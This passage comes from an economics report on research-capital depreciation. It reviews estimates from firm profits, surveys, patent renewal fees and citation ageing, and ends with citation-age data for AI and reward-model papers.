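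The formula explains most of this. For a given level of spending, the term r + δ − g + gδ shrinks roughly in proportion to M. If car sales grow at, say, 3 percent a year and θ stays the same, cutting both M and r from 8.9 to 1 percent lowers δ from 73.3 to about 11.5 percent. When each year's profit is small, research has to keep earning for longer to cover its cost.

Li and Hall describe this as a trade-off between the return a firm expects and the depreciation rate. In their view, if the return turns out lower than expected, the research has depreciated. Depreciation in this sense measures what shareholders lost. As with the steelmakers in Hall's data, that loss does not necessarily mean that the engineers' knowledge became less useful.

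Another problem is that the 8.9 percent used for M is profit as a share of assets, but the model multiplies M by sales, which makes it a profit margin. The two are equal only if an industry's assets are worth as much as its annual sales. Li and Hall found that the rates for motor vehicles, computer services, computer hardware, aerospace and instruments were the most sensitive to the assumed return. Those for software, semiconductors, communication equipment and pharmaceuticals moved much less, so they are better evidence. But the pharmaceutical rate falls to 6.7 percent, with a standard error of 7.4, when Li and Hall estimate from the data how quickly research becomes less productive.

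An earlier version of Li and Hall's paper also applied the model to the accounts of listed companies. Rates from industry data tended to be lower than those from company accounts, as Mead had argued they should be. Motor vehicles and computer system design were exceptions. The rate for motor vehicles was 56.0 percent from company accounts and 74.3 percent from industry data.

### How long research takes to become useful

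The evidence on gestation lags is more consistent than the evidence on depreciation. Pakes and Schankerman examined 49 manufacturing firms and considered lags of 1.2 to 2.5 years appropriate. In a 2010 US government survey, 6,381 firms reported an average of 1.94 years from the investment until it began to contribute to profit. Only 1.35 percent of the firms reported more than three years. Drug companies had the longest average lag, at four years.

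Some of these lags measure different delays. Moylan and Okubo (2020), in *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts*, distinguish the time needed to finish a project, one to two years, from the time between finishing it and using the results commercially, which ranges from one year to more than two. The Bureau's 1994 account assumed that projects took one year to finish and ignored the delay before commercial use. It treated unfinished research as an inventory, like a half-built ship, and added it to the capital stock on completion.

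The Bureau dropped the lag in 2006. According to Li and Hall, it reasoned that research adds to a firm's knowledge as soon as the firm pays for it. Dropping the lag has little effect on Li and Hall's depreciation rates. In their sensitivity test, it raises the rate from 27.7 to 31.3 percent for motor vehicles and lowers it from 40.0 to 37.3 percent for software. They suggest that removing the lag usually raises the rate because more research capital then earns the same profit, so each unit must lose value faster. They were puzzled that the rates for the three service industries, including software, mostly fell.

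The lag matters more when the timing of the benefit is important. Research that takes two years to become useful does not help with a need that arises next year, even if it never depreciates.

### Differences over time, between countries and between firms

Li and Hall also fitted the model to overlapping five-year periods, each starting two years after the last. The depreciation rate for software fell from the early 1990s to the early 2000s. They link this to the dominance of personal computers with Intel processors and Microsoft Windows, which gave programmers a more stable system to write for. The semiconductor rate fell after 2000, as progress in microprocessors slowed. Drug research also seems to have depreciated more slowly over time, while the average number of new drugs American regulators approved each year fell from 31 in the 1990s to 24 in the following decade.

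These trends fit the idea that knowledge becomes obsolete more slowly when a field advances more slowly. The evidence is thin, though, because Li and Hall estimated two parameters from five observations each time. The estimates for communication equipment and computer system design varied widely from period to period.

The comparison with Japan has similar weaknesses. For 2002 to 2012, the model gives depreciation rates of 38.8 percent for Japanese electrical machinery and 28.4 percent for information and communication equipment, which average 34 percent. The four closest American industries average 28 percent. But the industries don't match exactly, and Li and Hall assumed a 6 percent return for Japan and 8.9 percent for the United States.

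They interpret lower rates as a sign of technological leadership. Drug research depreciates at 16.4 percent in Japan and 11.2 percent in the United States, which they read as a slight American edge. The standard errors are about 5 percentage points each, so the difference could easily be chance. For cars, they infer a clear Japanese advantage from rates of 50.0 percent in Japan and 73.3 percent in the United States. When they assumed lower returns, the order reversed, with Japanese transport equipment at 26.9 percent and American motor vehicles at 11.9 percent, though the assumed returns in the two tables again differed, at 3 and 1 percent.

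*Empirical Research on Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* (Tonogi, Kitaoka and Li, 2015) applied Li's method to 20 Japanese industries and found results consistent with a survey of Japanese firms. The survey gives the model some outside support, to the extent that firms can answer its questions accurately.

In a separate study of American high-tech industries, Li found that market leaders' research depreciated more slowly than their followers' in every industry. Li and Hall explain that a firm with better resources can protect the value of its research. A leader may also face fewer rivals able to make its latest work obsolete. Two firms with similar knowledge can therefore have different depreciation rates because of their market positions.

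Li and several colleagues also applied the method to organizational capital, a firm's knowledge of how to run its business, which they measured from selling and administrative expenses. It depreciated much more slowly than R&D capital. Li and Hall infer that changes in profitability caused by competition are not the main reason organizational capital loses value.

### Asking firms how long research lasts

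A survey can avoid assumptions about profit by asking firms how many years their research stays in use, which is its service life. In *Service Lives of R&D Assets*, the UK's Office for National Statistics compared firms' answers with estimates from patent records while preparing to count research as investment. According to Li and Hall, the office surveyed 1,701 firms in 2011 and again in 2012, and about 43 percent responded. The median service life was six years.

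The repeated survey also showed how uncertain the answers were. Two answers for the same company differed by an average of 3.9 years when they came from the same person and 4.5 years when they came from different people. These differences are large compared with a median of six years. An American survey in 2010 did worse, with a response rate of 2.1 percent, and Li concluded that most respondents could not answer the questions about service lives correctly.

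Firms may know little more about their other assets. The *Academic Review of Asset Lives in the UK*, which the Office for National Statistics commissioned, found little evidence on how long assets of any kind stay in use. *Measuring the depreciation of intangibles using Search Volume Data* (Poquiz, 2024) proposes inferring the depreciation of software and creative works from Google searches. This avoids relying on managers' memories, but people may stop searching for a program long before they stop using it.

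An accurate service life doesn't determine a single depreciation rate, because statisticians usually calculate the rate by dividing a number they choose by the life in years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Overview of Capital Inputs for the BLS Multifactor Productivity Measures* reports that the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses 1.65 for equipment and 0.91 for structures. The table applies three possible numbers to the service lives that appear in the research on depreciation.

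| Average service life | 1 ÷ life | 1.65 ÷ life | 2 ÷ life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 years | 23 percent | 38 percent | 47 percent |
| 6 years | 17 percent | 28 percent | 33 percent |
| 10 years | 10 percent | 17 percent | 20 percent |

Dividing 1 by the service life of research in years gives the correct depreciation rate if the same share of research goes out of use every year and the rest keeps its full value. Dividing 2 by the service life is suitable if spending is steady and research loses value in equal yearly amounts until none is left. Nobody has shown which pattern describes research better.

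This weakens one argument for Li and Hall's high depreciation rate for car research, 73.3 percent. An earlier British survey gave car research an average life of 4.3 years. Li and Hall convert this to a rate of 40 percent, which they call "not inconsistent" with 73.3 percent. The table suggests a rate between 23 and 47 percent, which is closer to the 27.7 and 33.1 percent in their checks than to 73.3 percent.

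### The rates that agencies adopted

| Account | Depreciation rate for business research |
|---|---|
| United States, 2002 | 11 percent |
| United States, 2006, base case | 15 percent |
| United States, 2006, featured version | About 16 percent in 1959, rising to 23 percent in 2002 |
| United States, 2007 | Chemicals 11 percent, computers and electronics 16.5, transport equipment 18, all other 15 |
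| United States, since 2013 | Profit model for some research-intensive industries |
| United Kingdom | 16 percent for all industries |
| Eurostat's default | Ten-year life, or roughly 20 percent |

The American figures before 2013 came from satellite accounts, where the Bureau could experiment without changing official GDP. Moylan and Okubo explain that 11 percent was about the midpoint of the estimates available at the time. The rising rate in 2006 was an assumption based on physical assets. The Bureau applied the depreciation rate for equipment and software before 1987 and the rate for information-processing equipment afterwards, because it thought technology was changing faster. Li and Hall's later estimates of depreciation rates for software and semiconductors fell during part of that period.

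For the 2007 industry rates, Mead took the midpoint of the published estimates for each industry, leaving out Hall's, and then adjusted the midpoints to centre more closely on 15 percent. The estimates for transport equipment ran from 14 to 27 percent, with a midpoint of 20.5, and the Bureau adopted 18. For chemicals they ran from 1 to 18 percent, with a midpoint of 9.5, and it adopted 11. The rates partly preserve the ranking of industries in earlier research, but their average level comes largely from the conventional 15 percent rate, so they are not independent evidence for it.

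Mead also applied 15 percent to government and non-profit research. He described this as a lower rate, chosen because such research is closer to basic science and probably depreciates more slowly, but it was higher than the rate for chemical companies.

The British rate of 16 percent is close to one divided by the survey's median life of six years, whereas two divided by that life would be 33 percent. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, recommends its ten-year life only for countries that have no survey or other research to use. According to Li and Hall, many countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, have adopted rates near 15 or 20 percent. Li and Hall object that using similar rates everywhere implies that technology and competition change at a similar pace in every country.

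A statistical agency can tolerate a crude depreciation rate partly because GDP, its most prominent figure, hardly depends on it. When the accounts count a company's research as investment, GDP rises by the amount the company spent, whatever the depreciation rate. The rate does affect the estimated stock of research capital and GDP after depreciation. For government and non-profit research, it also affects GDP itself, because the accounts include depreciation in the value of the services that this research provides.

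The American national accounts now distinguish 17 categories of research asset, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In *Data Dashboard*, Poleg calculated from Bureau of Economic Analysis data that depreciation in 2024 equalled 24.4 percent of the stock of private intellectual property, compared with 13.7 percent for equipment. The intellectual property stock includes software, films, books and music as well as research, so 24.4 percent is not a depreciation rate for research. It also reflects the rates the Bureau of Economic Analysis had already assigned to each kind of asset.

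## Estimates from patent renewal fees and inventors' reports

In most countries, the owner of a patent must pay a yearly fee to keep it in force, and the fee rises as the patent ages. An owner who stops paying presumably thinks the protection is no longer worth the fee. Patent offices record these lapses, so economists can estimate how fast income from patents declines without knowing what the research cost or assuming a profit rate. Most of their estimates lie between 2 and 27 percent a year. Australian inventors' revenue reports suggest a rate near the low end of that range.

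### When an owner stops paying

Let E(t) be what a patent earns its owner in year t, F(t) the fee for that year, and f the yearly growth of the fee. If earnings shrink by the depreciation rate δ each year, the owner should renew at age t as long as:

E(0) × (1 − δ)^t ≥ F(0) × (1 + f)^t

When deciding whether to renew a patent, the owner only needs to consider the coming year. Earnings fall and the fee rises over time, so a patent that earns less than its fee this year will do so in every later year too.

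Suppose the fee starts at $100 and rises by 10 percent a year, and the patent earns $800 at first.

| Age of patent | Fee | Earnings if δ is 10 percent | Earnings if δ is 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $800 | $800 |
| 5 | $161 | $472 | $190 |
| 6 | $177 | $425 | $142 |
| 10 | $259 | $279 | $45 |
| 11 | $285 | $251 | $34 |

The owner lets the patent lapse at age 6 if δ is 25 percent and at age 11 if δ is 10 percent. Actual fees can rise even faster. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, large American owners now pay $2,150 three and a half years after the grant and $8,280 at eleven and a half years, an increase of about 18 percent a year.

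Economists can see when a patent lapses but not what it earned. A patent that earned only $300 at first, and whose earnings fell 10 percent a year, would also lapse at age 6. To distinguish fast decay from low initial earnings, they assume a shape for the distribution of initial earnings and compare patents that faced different fees.

### The first estimate

Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, used the share of patents that owners renewed at each age in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland from 1930 to 1939. They assumed that initial earnings follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few patents earn far more than the rest. The stopping rule then gives a simple equation:

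log(share renewed) = constant − a × (f + δ) × t

The parameter a measures how quickly patents become rarer at higher earnings. Fees grew by 8.5 percent a year in the Netherlands and 14.3 percent in Switzerland, with France and Britain in between. If a and δ are the same everywhere, differences in fee growth explain why patents lapse faster in some countries than in others. Comparing the countries therefore determines a, and the overall speed of lapsing then determines δ.

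Pakes and Schankerman estimated a at 0.57, which means that doubling the fee would leave about two-thirds of the patents worth renewing. They estimated δ at 0.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.36. Economists usually quote this as 25 percent a year, but it is a continuous rate, so the loss over a full year is 22 percent (with an interval of 16 to 30 percent) and the half-life is 2.8 years.

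The equation fits the data closely, but separating a from δ depends on only four fee schedules. The assumption that a and δ are the same in every country narrowly passed a statistical test. Pakes and Schankerman also left out Germany, where the pattern of lapses did not fit a Pareto distribution.

They checked the result against a 1960s survey in which about 35 firms reported how long their applied research lasted before it was "virtually obsolete". The average for new products was nine years. If "virtually obsolete" means that revenue has fallen to 10 percent of its initial level, the annual decay rate is 0.26. The rate is 0.33 with a 5 percent cut-off and 0.21 with a 15 percent cut-off.

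### Why it was higher than the rates then in use

Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that research capital loses 4 to 7 percent of its value a year, and Griliches had used 10 percent as an upper limit. Pakes and Schankerman thought these rates were too low because researchers had treated knowledge like machinery. Imitation and obsolescence can cut the income an owner earns from knowledge long before a machine would wear out.

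The survey answers support estimates above 5 percent a year. At 5 percent, research would still bring in 64 percent of its initial revenue after nine years, and few firms would call that virtually obsolete.

The higher depreciation rate also helped explain why American firms had not increased their research budgets. Earlier studies put the private return to research at 30 to 45 percent a year, yet manufacturers' own spending on research had stayed at 1.9 percent of sales from 1963 to 1974. Pakes and Schankerman recalculated the return using faster depreciation and a two-year gestation lag, and corrected for double counting. This lowered the estimated net return to between 7.5 and 17.4 percent, compared with about 8 percent for ordinary capital.

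### Patents after 1950

The same two economists, Schankerman and Pakes, repeated the exercise in *Estimates of the Value of Patent Rights in European Countries* (1985) with nearly all the patents applied for in three countries since 1950. They grouped patents into cohorts by year of application and let both the average initial earnings of each cohort and the decay rate vary over time.

| Country | Years of application | Decay rate in the 1950s | Decay rate in the 1970s |
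|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1950–1976 | 26 percent (standard error 5) | 17 percent |
| Germany | 1952–1978 | 12 percent (standard error 4) | 11 percent |
| France | 1951–1979 | No data | 11 percent (standard error 4) |

For the 1950s, two standard errors on either side give intervals of roughly 16 to 36 percent for Britain, 4 to 20 percent for Germany, and 3 to 19 percent for France. The British rate is close to the one from the 1930s, but the German and French rates are below the conventional 15 percent. Schankerman and Pakes considered the decline over time tentative.

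They suggest that Germany's depreciation rate was lower because its patent office was stricter. It granted only about 35 percent of applications, compared with 83 percent in Britain and 93 percent in France, so the inventions it approved may have earned more and kept their value longer.

Low initial earnings can easily be mistaken for fast decay, as in the French estimate. Schankerman and Pakes got a French rate of 25 percent when they assumed that every cohort started with the same distribution of earnings, but 10 percent when they let cohorts differ. The French renewal records covered only 1970 to 1981, so the oldest patents in them came from the 1950s, when the average patent was worth less. Treating all cohorts as equal probably made these patents seem to have lost value they never had.

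Their 1984 study did not allow for differences between cohorts. It also used a Pareto distribution, which fitted the later data less well than a lognormal distribution. In both distributions, a few patents earn far more than the rest. The 25 percent estimate is therefore less certain than its interval suggests.

Owners of new patents may not know what they will earn, so they may pay a renewal fee that exceeds the year's earnings to keep the chance of finding a profitable use. Pakes (1984) modelled this behaviour in *Patents as Options* and found that it mattered mainly in the first few years. Schankerman and Pakes therefore used only renewals after age three in Germany and age five in the other two countries.

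### Asking inventors what their inventions earned

*Econometric Evidence on the R&D Depreciation Rate* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2017) used inventors' own estimates instead of inferring earnings from patent lapses. In 2007, researchers at the University of Melbourne surveyed Australian inventors who had applied for patents between 1986 and 2005. They asked how much the invention had earned in sales and in licence fees, and what price the inventor would accept for it today. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe had usable answers for 2,259 inventions, which were 8.8 years old on average.

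They assumed that 30 percent of sales was profit and calculated the share of each invention's total value that was still to come:

share remaining = price today / (price today + 0.3 × past sales + past licence fees)

For example, an inventor might report past sales of $1.5 million and licence fees of $50,000, and want $750,000 for the invention. In that case, 60 percent of its value remains. If the invention is ten years old, it has lost about 5 percent of its value a year.

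De Rassenfosse and Jaffe estimated an average rate of 6 percent a year across all inventions when they assumed a constant rate from the start. The data fitted better when they allowed for a separate early loss. In their preferred estimates, inventions lost about 9 percent a year for the first two years and only 1.5 to 2.3 percent a year after that. At 2.3 percent, the half-life is about 30 years. Rates differed little between industries, although drugs had among the lowest. The published version of their paper, *Econometric evidence on the depreciation of innovations* (2018), gives a range of 2 to 7 percent.

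### Why the inventors' rate is so low

These rates are far below the 27.5 percent that Hall estimated from share prices and below most renewal estimates. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe list later renewal studies with rates of 11 to 19, 6 to 11 and 13 to 27 percent. Only one, by Jean Lanjouw, found rates as low as 2 to 6 percent.

Part of the gap arises because an invention can keep its value after its patent lapses. A renewal fee pays for the right to exclude others, so owners stop renewing when the extra income from that right falls below the fee. Pakes and Simpson (1989) treat the value of patent protection and the value of the patented idea as separate questions. In the Australian survey, 54 percent of the inventions whose patents had lapsed were still worth more than $100,000 to their inventors. Renewal data would show these patents as worth less than the fee.

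Inventors may also ask too much for their own inventions. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe calculate that if asking prices were 50 percent too high, the depreciation rates in their preferred versions would rise to between 2.6 and 3.7 percent. The median inventor's answers implied that 77 percent of the invention's value was still to come, but at a rate of 15 percent a year, an invention of average age would have only 24 percent left. For the true rate to be 15 percent with past earnings unchanged, the asking price would have to be about ten times too high.

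An error that large is possible for some inventions. If an inventor has never sold anything but still wants $750,000 for an invention, it would appear to have kept more than 90 percent of its value, whether it is three years old or twenty. The survey cannot show whether a buyer would pay that price. This makes the lowest depreciation rates doubtful, particularly for inventions that never reached a market.

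Hall's share-price estimate and the Australian survey also cover different research. Hall's stock of research capital includes all research spending, even on projects that failed. If investors give failed projects no value, her method counts the loss as depreciation. The survey includes only research that produced something an inventor thought worth patenting, so its depreciation rate should be lower even if everybody valued the inventions correctly.

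### What the renewal method misses

Many firms protect what they know through secrecy or by staying ahead of rivals, and none of that knowledge appears in renewal records. Leaving it out probably makes the estimated rate too low, because patents are supposed to slow imitation. Pakes and Schankerman point out that a firm has reason to apply for a patent only if it does so. In the Australian data, inventions with a granted patent lost value 1 to 2 percentage points a year more slowly than those without one, though only when the inventor thought the patent gave effective protection. But the inventions without patents in that comparison were ones whose owners had applied for a patent and been unsuccessful. A well-kept secret may last much longer than a patent, and de Rassenfosse and Jaffe give the Coca-Cola formula as an example.

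Li and Hall note that renewal fees are too low to reveal much about the most valuable patents. Owners of these patents pay every year until the legal limit, so economists learn only that the patents earned more than the last fee. Yet Schankerman and Pakes found that most of the total value of patents lay in this group, especially in the top 5 percent. They had to assume that these patents lose value at the same rate as the less valuable ones that lapse.

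If valuable patents decay more slowly, the estimated rate is too high for the stock as a whole. For example, suppose 90 patents each earn $100 a year and lose 25 percent annually, while 10 each earn $10,000 and lose 5 percent. Nearly all the lapses would come from the first group, so the estimate would be close to 25 percent, but the total income from all 100 patents would fall by less than 7 percent in the first year. Patents in Germany have both higher initial earnings and slower decay, which suggests that the estimate is indeed too high. But valuable inventions also attract more imitators, which speeds up their decay, and renewal records cannot show which effect is larger.

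Renewal decisions also leave out any benefit to people other than the patent's owner, and that benefit may grow once the patent lapses. Pakes and Schankerman, like Griliches, thought that the social rate of depreciation might well be lower than the private one. The renewal estimates therefore probably overstate how fast inventions lose their usefulness. A modeller who applied 25 percent to safety knowledge would be using the rate at which exclusive rights lose value to their owners.

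De Rassenfosse and Jaffe identify one exception, which is that newer work can make an invention less useful to other inventors while its owner's sales hold up. The invention's social value then falls faster than its value to the owner. Neither renewal fees nor an owner's revenue would reveal this, but citations from later patents might.

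## Estimates from the ageing of citations

Patents cite the earlier patents they build on. Later inventors may keep citing an invention long after its owner has stopped earning money from it, so citations come closer to measuring what knowledge is worth to society than revenue, share prices or renewal fees do. The main American study suggests that technical knowledge lost an average of about 7 percent of its usefulness to inventors each year over the twentieth century, and was losing it faster by 1990.

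Citations still measure only part of an invention's social value. They reflect what it contributes to later inventions, but not how it benefits the people who use it. For example, a drug that cures patients for thirty years may attract no citations after the first ten.

### Counting new ideas instead of years

Caballero and Jaffe (1993), in *How High are the Giants' Shoulders*, separate two effects that a new idea has on an old one. It takes customers from products based on the old idea, which hurts the owner. It may also make the old idea less useful as a starting point for further inventions, and this is the effect that should show up in citations. In slightly different notation, they model the chance that a new patent cites an old one as:

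citation frequency = p × e^(−λn) × (1 − e^(−μt))

Here t is the number of years since the old idea appeared, and n is the number of new ideas since then. The potency, p, is the initial usefulness of ideas from the year the old idea appeared. The middle term describes obsolescence, as each new idea makes the old one a little less useful. The last term describes diffusion, rising from zero towards one as inventors learn about the old idea, at a speed set by μ.

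The important choice is to make obsolescence depend on the amount of new invention (n) instead of time (t). Old ideas would then stay useful indefinitely if invention stopped, and go out of date twice as fast if inventors worked twice as fast.

Caballero and Jaffe took a random 1 percent of the patents granted in the United States from 1975 to 1992, a sample of 12,592, and traced their 81,777 citations back to 1900. Because ideas can't be counted directly, they counted patents and adjusted for estimated changes in the average number of ideas per patent.

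They put μ at about 0.7, which means knowledge took an average of 1.4 years to reach other inventors. To test the rest of the formula, they first assumed that obsolescence depends on years. Replacing years with the number of patents reduced the sum of squared errors by about 30 percent.

The annual rate of obsolescence rose from about 3 percent at the start of the twentieth century to between 10 and 12 percent in 1990, with a pause in the 1970s. This shortened the half-life from about 23 years to about six. The average rate of 7 percent is well below the conventional 15 percent for business research, and about a quarter of the 27.5 percent that Hall estimated from share prices.

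Caballero and Jaffe inferred the rates for the early decades indirectly, because every citing patent in the sample dates from 1975 or later. They assumed that a new idea always makes older ones obsolete to the same degree, so their annual rate rises and falls with the number of new ideas. Measuring a patent's age by the number of later patents fits the data better than measuring it in years, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it. Because the patent office granted fewer patents early in the century, counting patents makes the oldest ones lose relevance more slowly than counting years does. A curve in years that started steep and then flattened might improve the fit in part for the same reason, and Caballero and Jaffe report that allowing for a longer tail does improve it.

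They also found a large fall in potency. After allowing for obsolescence, the average idea from the beginning of the twentieth century had contributed about five times as much to later inventions as a recent one. They calculated that this fall had shrunk the stock of public knowledge available to inventors by about 30 percent between 1960 and 1990. The fall in potency is separate from depreciation. A patent may have few citations because it went out of date quickly or because it was never much use to other inventors.

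The formula implies that faster invention lowers the total stock of useful knowledge, because more of the ideas are too new for most inventors to know. If inventors heard about every new idea immediately, the pace of invention would not affect the stock, since doubling it would produce twice as many ideas each year but each would last half as long. With μ at 0.7, doubling the pace so that obsolescence rises from 7 to 14 percent a year lowers the stock by about 8 percent.

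Caballero and Jaffe estimated the loss to owners separately, from the patents and stock-market values of 567 large American firms between 1965 and 1981. A firm that stopped inventing would lose about 4 percent of its value a year relative to its industry. This isn't a full private depreciation rate, because it is relative to other firms in the industry and covers only what a firm loses to newer inventions. That may be why it is lower than the 7 percent for usefulness to inventors, even though Griliches and others expected private value to fall faster than social value.

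### Electronics, drugs and the peak in citations

Jaffe and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Flows of Knowledge from Universities and Federal Labs*, used a similar formula to compare technologies. They had far more data, covering citations made between 1977 and 1993 to about 137,000 patents owned by American companies, universities and the federal government. They went back to measuring obsolescence in years:

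citation frequency = α × e^(−β₁t) × (1 − e^(−β₂t))

β₁ is the speed of obsolescence, β₂ is the speed of diffusion, and α is a multiplier that is larger for groups of patents that attract more citations at every age. Citations peak after about 1/β₁ years. The table shows the annual rates and peak ages implied by the estimates of β₁.

| Field of the cited patent | Obsolescence term, loss per year | Age at which citations peak |
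|---|---|---|
| Electronics, optics and nuclear | 22.5 percent | 3.9 years |
| Chemicals, except drugs | 20.5 percent | 4.4 years |
| Mechanical | 18.8 percent | 4.8 years |
| Other | 18.0 percent | 5.1 years |
| Drugs and medical | 16.9 percent | 5.4 years |

Computing has no category of its own, and electronics is the nearest.

An electronics patent illustrates how the formula produces a peak in citations. Its β₁ is 0.255, so the obsolescence term falls from 0.775 in year one to 0.078 in year ten, or to about a tenth. The estimated β₂ is so small, about 0.0000035, that the diffusion term grows almost in a straight line and is ten times as large in year ten as in year one. The two changes almost cancel, so the patent attracts about as many citations in year ten as in year one. In between, citations peak at nearly twice that level.

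| Years since grant | Electronics patent, citations as a share of its peak | Drug patent, citations as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 | 97 percent | 100 percent |
| 10 | 54 percent | 79 percent |
| 20 | 8 percent | 25 percent |
| 30 | 1 percent | 6 percent |

One year after the grant, electronics patents attract about 40 percent more citations than drug patents, but after twenty years they attract little more than a third as many. Jaffe and Trajtenberg suggest that follow-up work on drugs comes late because drug research and regulatory approval take so long.

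The field results show how far private and social rates can diverge. Drugs had the highest rate of any industry in Caballero and Jaffe's stock-market estimates, at about 25 percent a year, but they have the lowest in the citation estimates. A new drug can evidently ruin the market for an older one without making the older one less useful to researchers. Caballero and Jaffe warn, though, that part of the variation between industries arises because patents record new ideas better in some industries than in others.

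All the obsolescence rates in the first table are far above Caballero and Jaffe's 7 percent, but the citation patterns differ less than this suggests. In Caballero and Jaffe's estimates, μ is 0.7, so diffusion is 97 percent complete after five years and the later decline comes almost entirely from obsolescence. Jaffe and Trajtenberg did not estimate a separate base level for α, so their β₂ reflects the general rarity of citations as well as diffusion. β₂ is therefore tiny, and the diffusion term is still rising after thirty years, so the obsolescence term must fall faster to match the same data. For "other" patents, citations at age ten are falling by about 9 percent a year, half the obsolescence rate in the table. A modeller should use the rate at which citations themselves decline, because β₁ alone overstates it.

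Ownership made less difference than technology. Federal patents went out of date about 7 percent more slowly than corporate ones, and university patents about 2 percent more slowly. Federal patents from the early 1980s started with 31 percent fewer citations than corporate patents, but under the formula they would catch up after about thirty years.

### What citations miss or distort

A patent granted in 1990 had only three years to collect citations before Jaffe and Trajtenberg's data ended, so comparing its total with that of a 1970 patent would understate the value of recent inventions. This problem, called truncation, is fairly easy to correct. Jaffe and Trajtenberg compared patents at the same age and divided the number of citations by the number of patents that could have made them, so a 1990 patent affects only the first three years of the citation curve. Caballero and Jaffe started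 from the citing patent, whose list of references is complete on the day it is granted. Neither method can show how the newest patents will age. Estimates for later ages come entirely from old inventions, so if knowledge in a field has recently begun to age faster, the curve will understate how fast it now ages.

Citation habits also changed. The average patent in Caballero and Jaffe's sample cited 5.0 earlier patents in 1975 and 8.0 in 1990, as computers made old patents easier to search and the patent office seemed to become stricter about enforcing the duty to disclose related inventions. Both studies allow for this by giving each citing year its own multiplier. Without the multipliers, obsolescence would look much slower, because data on very old patents come mainly from recent years, when inventors cited more of everything. The multipliers cannot show whether inventors had really begun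 to use more old knowledge. Caballero and Jaffe assumed that they had not, partly because research productivity did not appear to rise after 1975.

The effect of a patent's age is hard to separate from the effects of the patent's year and the citing year, because age is the difference between those two years. If ten-year-old patents get fewer citations than five-year-old ones, they may have aged more, or they may come from a year that produced weaker patents. Jaffe and Trajtenberg separated these effects by assuming a particular curve and grouping the cited patents into five-year periods, so their estimate depends on both choices. Mehta, Rysman and Simcoe, in *Identifying the age profile of patent citations*, found that citations to a patent do not really start until the patent office grants it. Some applications wait longer than others, so patents from the same application year can differ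 in age when age is counted from the grant. Comparing them gives an estimate of ageing that depends less on the assumed curve.

The patent examiner decides which citations a patent finally carries, and may add patents the inventor had never heard of. Applicants have mixed incentives, since a citation can narrow what their patent covers but leaving out an important one can invalidate it. The yearly multipliers correct for these effects as long as examiners and inventors tend to cite patents of similar ages. If examiners tend to cite older patents, the estimated obsolescence is too slow, and neither study corrects for that.

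Some citations reflect a firm building on its own work, which is a private benefit. In *International Knowledge Flows*, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (1998) found that patents belonging to the same firm are more likely to cite each other, and do so sooner. Early citations are therefore a poorer guide to social value than later ones.

Inventors stop citing an idea once everybody knows it. This is the most awkward distortion in the estimates, and nobody has corrected for it. An engineer who designs a circuit today depends on the transistor but has no reason to cite its patent. When citations fall to zero while an idea is still in use, the estimated rate of obsolescence is too high. The error is probably largest for the most important ideas, since those are the ones that become common knowledge.

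### Scientific papers

Citations to scientific papers also rise to a peak and then fade. In *Attention decay in science*, Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2015) studied English-language papers published up to 2010 in medicine, molecular biology, chemistry and physics, focusing on the most cited tenth. In most fields, yearly citations peaked two to seven years after publication. The later decline was usually closer to a fixed percentage a year than to a curve with a longer tail, but citations levelled off before reaching zero, on average after more than twenty years.

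Half-life here means the time until a paper's yearly citations drop below half their peak for good. This differs from the half-life of a stock with a constant depreciation rate, because a paper's citations may dip below half their peak and recover several times. Citations declined faster in physics and chemistry than in biology and medicine. Citations to papers ranked between the top 11 and 30 percent by popularity declined almost twice as fast as citations to the top tenth.

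*The Aging Effect in Evolving Scientific Citation Networks* (2021) provides a rough comparison with computer science. It fitted an exponential curve to the decline in the attraction of early papers and found an exponent of 0.781 for computer science and 0.714 for physics, which means the decay is slightly faster in computer science. These exponents are not annual depreciation rates, because they describe a measure of collective attention over two-year intervals and the fitted curve includes an added constant.

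Whether science is ageing faster depends on how one measures time. In years, the half-lives that Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues calculated got steadily shorter in all four fields. But the number of papers published in the field between a paper's peak and the end of its half-life stayed roughly constant. Caballero and Jaffe found something similar for patents, using a different method. Under a different definition, in which a paper's half-life ends the first time its citations fall below half their peak, the number of papers published in that interval has risen over the years.

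The two studies also explain the pattern differently. Caballero and Jaffe attribute it to new ideas making old ones less useful. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues put more weight on limited attention, since a researcher can read only so many papers while the number available keeps growing. If so, a paper can lose readers even though everything in it is still true and useful. The citation counts are consistent with either explanation.

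Reference lists give yet another result. Earlier studies cited by Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues found that the average age of the works scientists refer to was increasing. They suggest that scientists were drawing on older literature, which left less attention for recent papers.

### Machine learning and AI safety

AI papers increasingly cite recent work. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, examined about 300,000 papers in 15 fields on the preprint server arXiv. In the AI fields, the average age of a paper's references fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found a steady decline in the age of works cited by industry-funded AI papers between 2018 and 2022.

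The measurement closest to AI safety covers papers on reward models, a standard tool for making AI systems behave as people want. A reward model scores another model's answers so that developers can train that model to give better ones. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compared papers on reward models with papers on two other ways of judging a model's output.

| Subject of the citing papers | Average age of cited papers | Share of citations to papers less than two years old |
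|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 3.6 years | 62.2 percent |
| Language models as judges | 3.8 years | 68.5 percent |
| Evaluation metrics | 5.0 years | 46.8 percent |

Converting 3.6 years into a depreciation rate would be a mistake, because most papers in a growing field are recent and even a researcher who picked references at random would mostly cite recent work. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models, traces this objection to a 1970 paper by Line, who argued for correcting measures of obsolescence for growth in the number of publications. If a literature had long grown by 32 percent a year and researchers cited every earlier paper with equal probability, the average cited paper would be 3.6 years old even though nothing had become obsolete.

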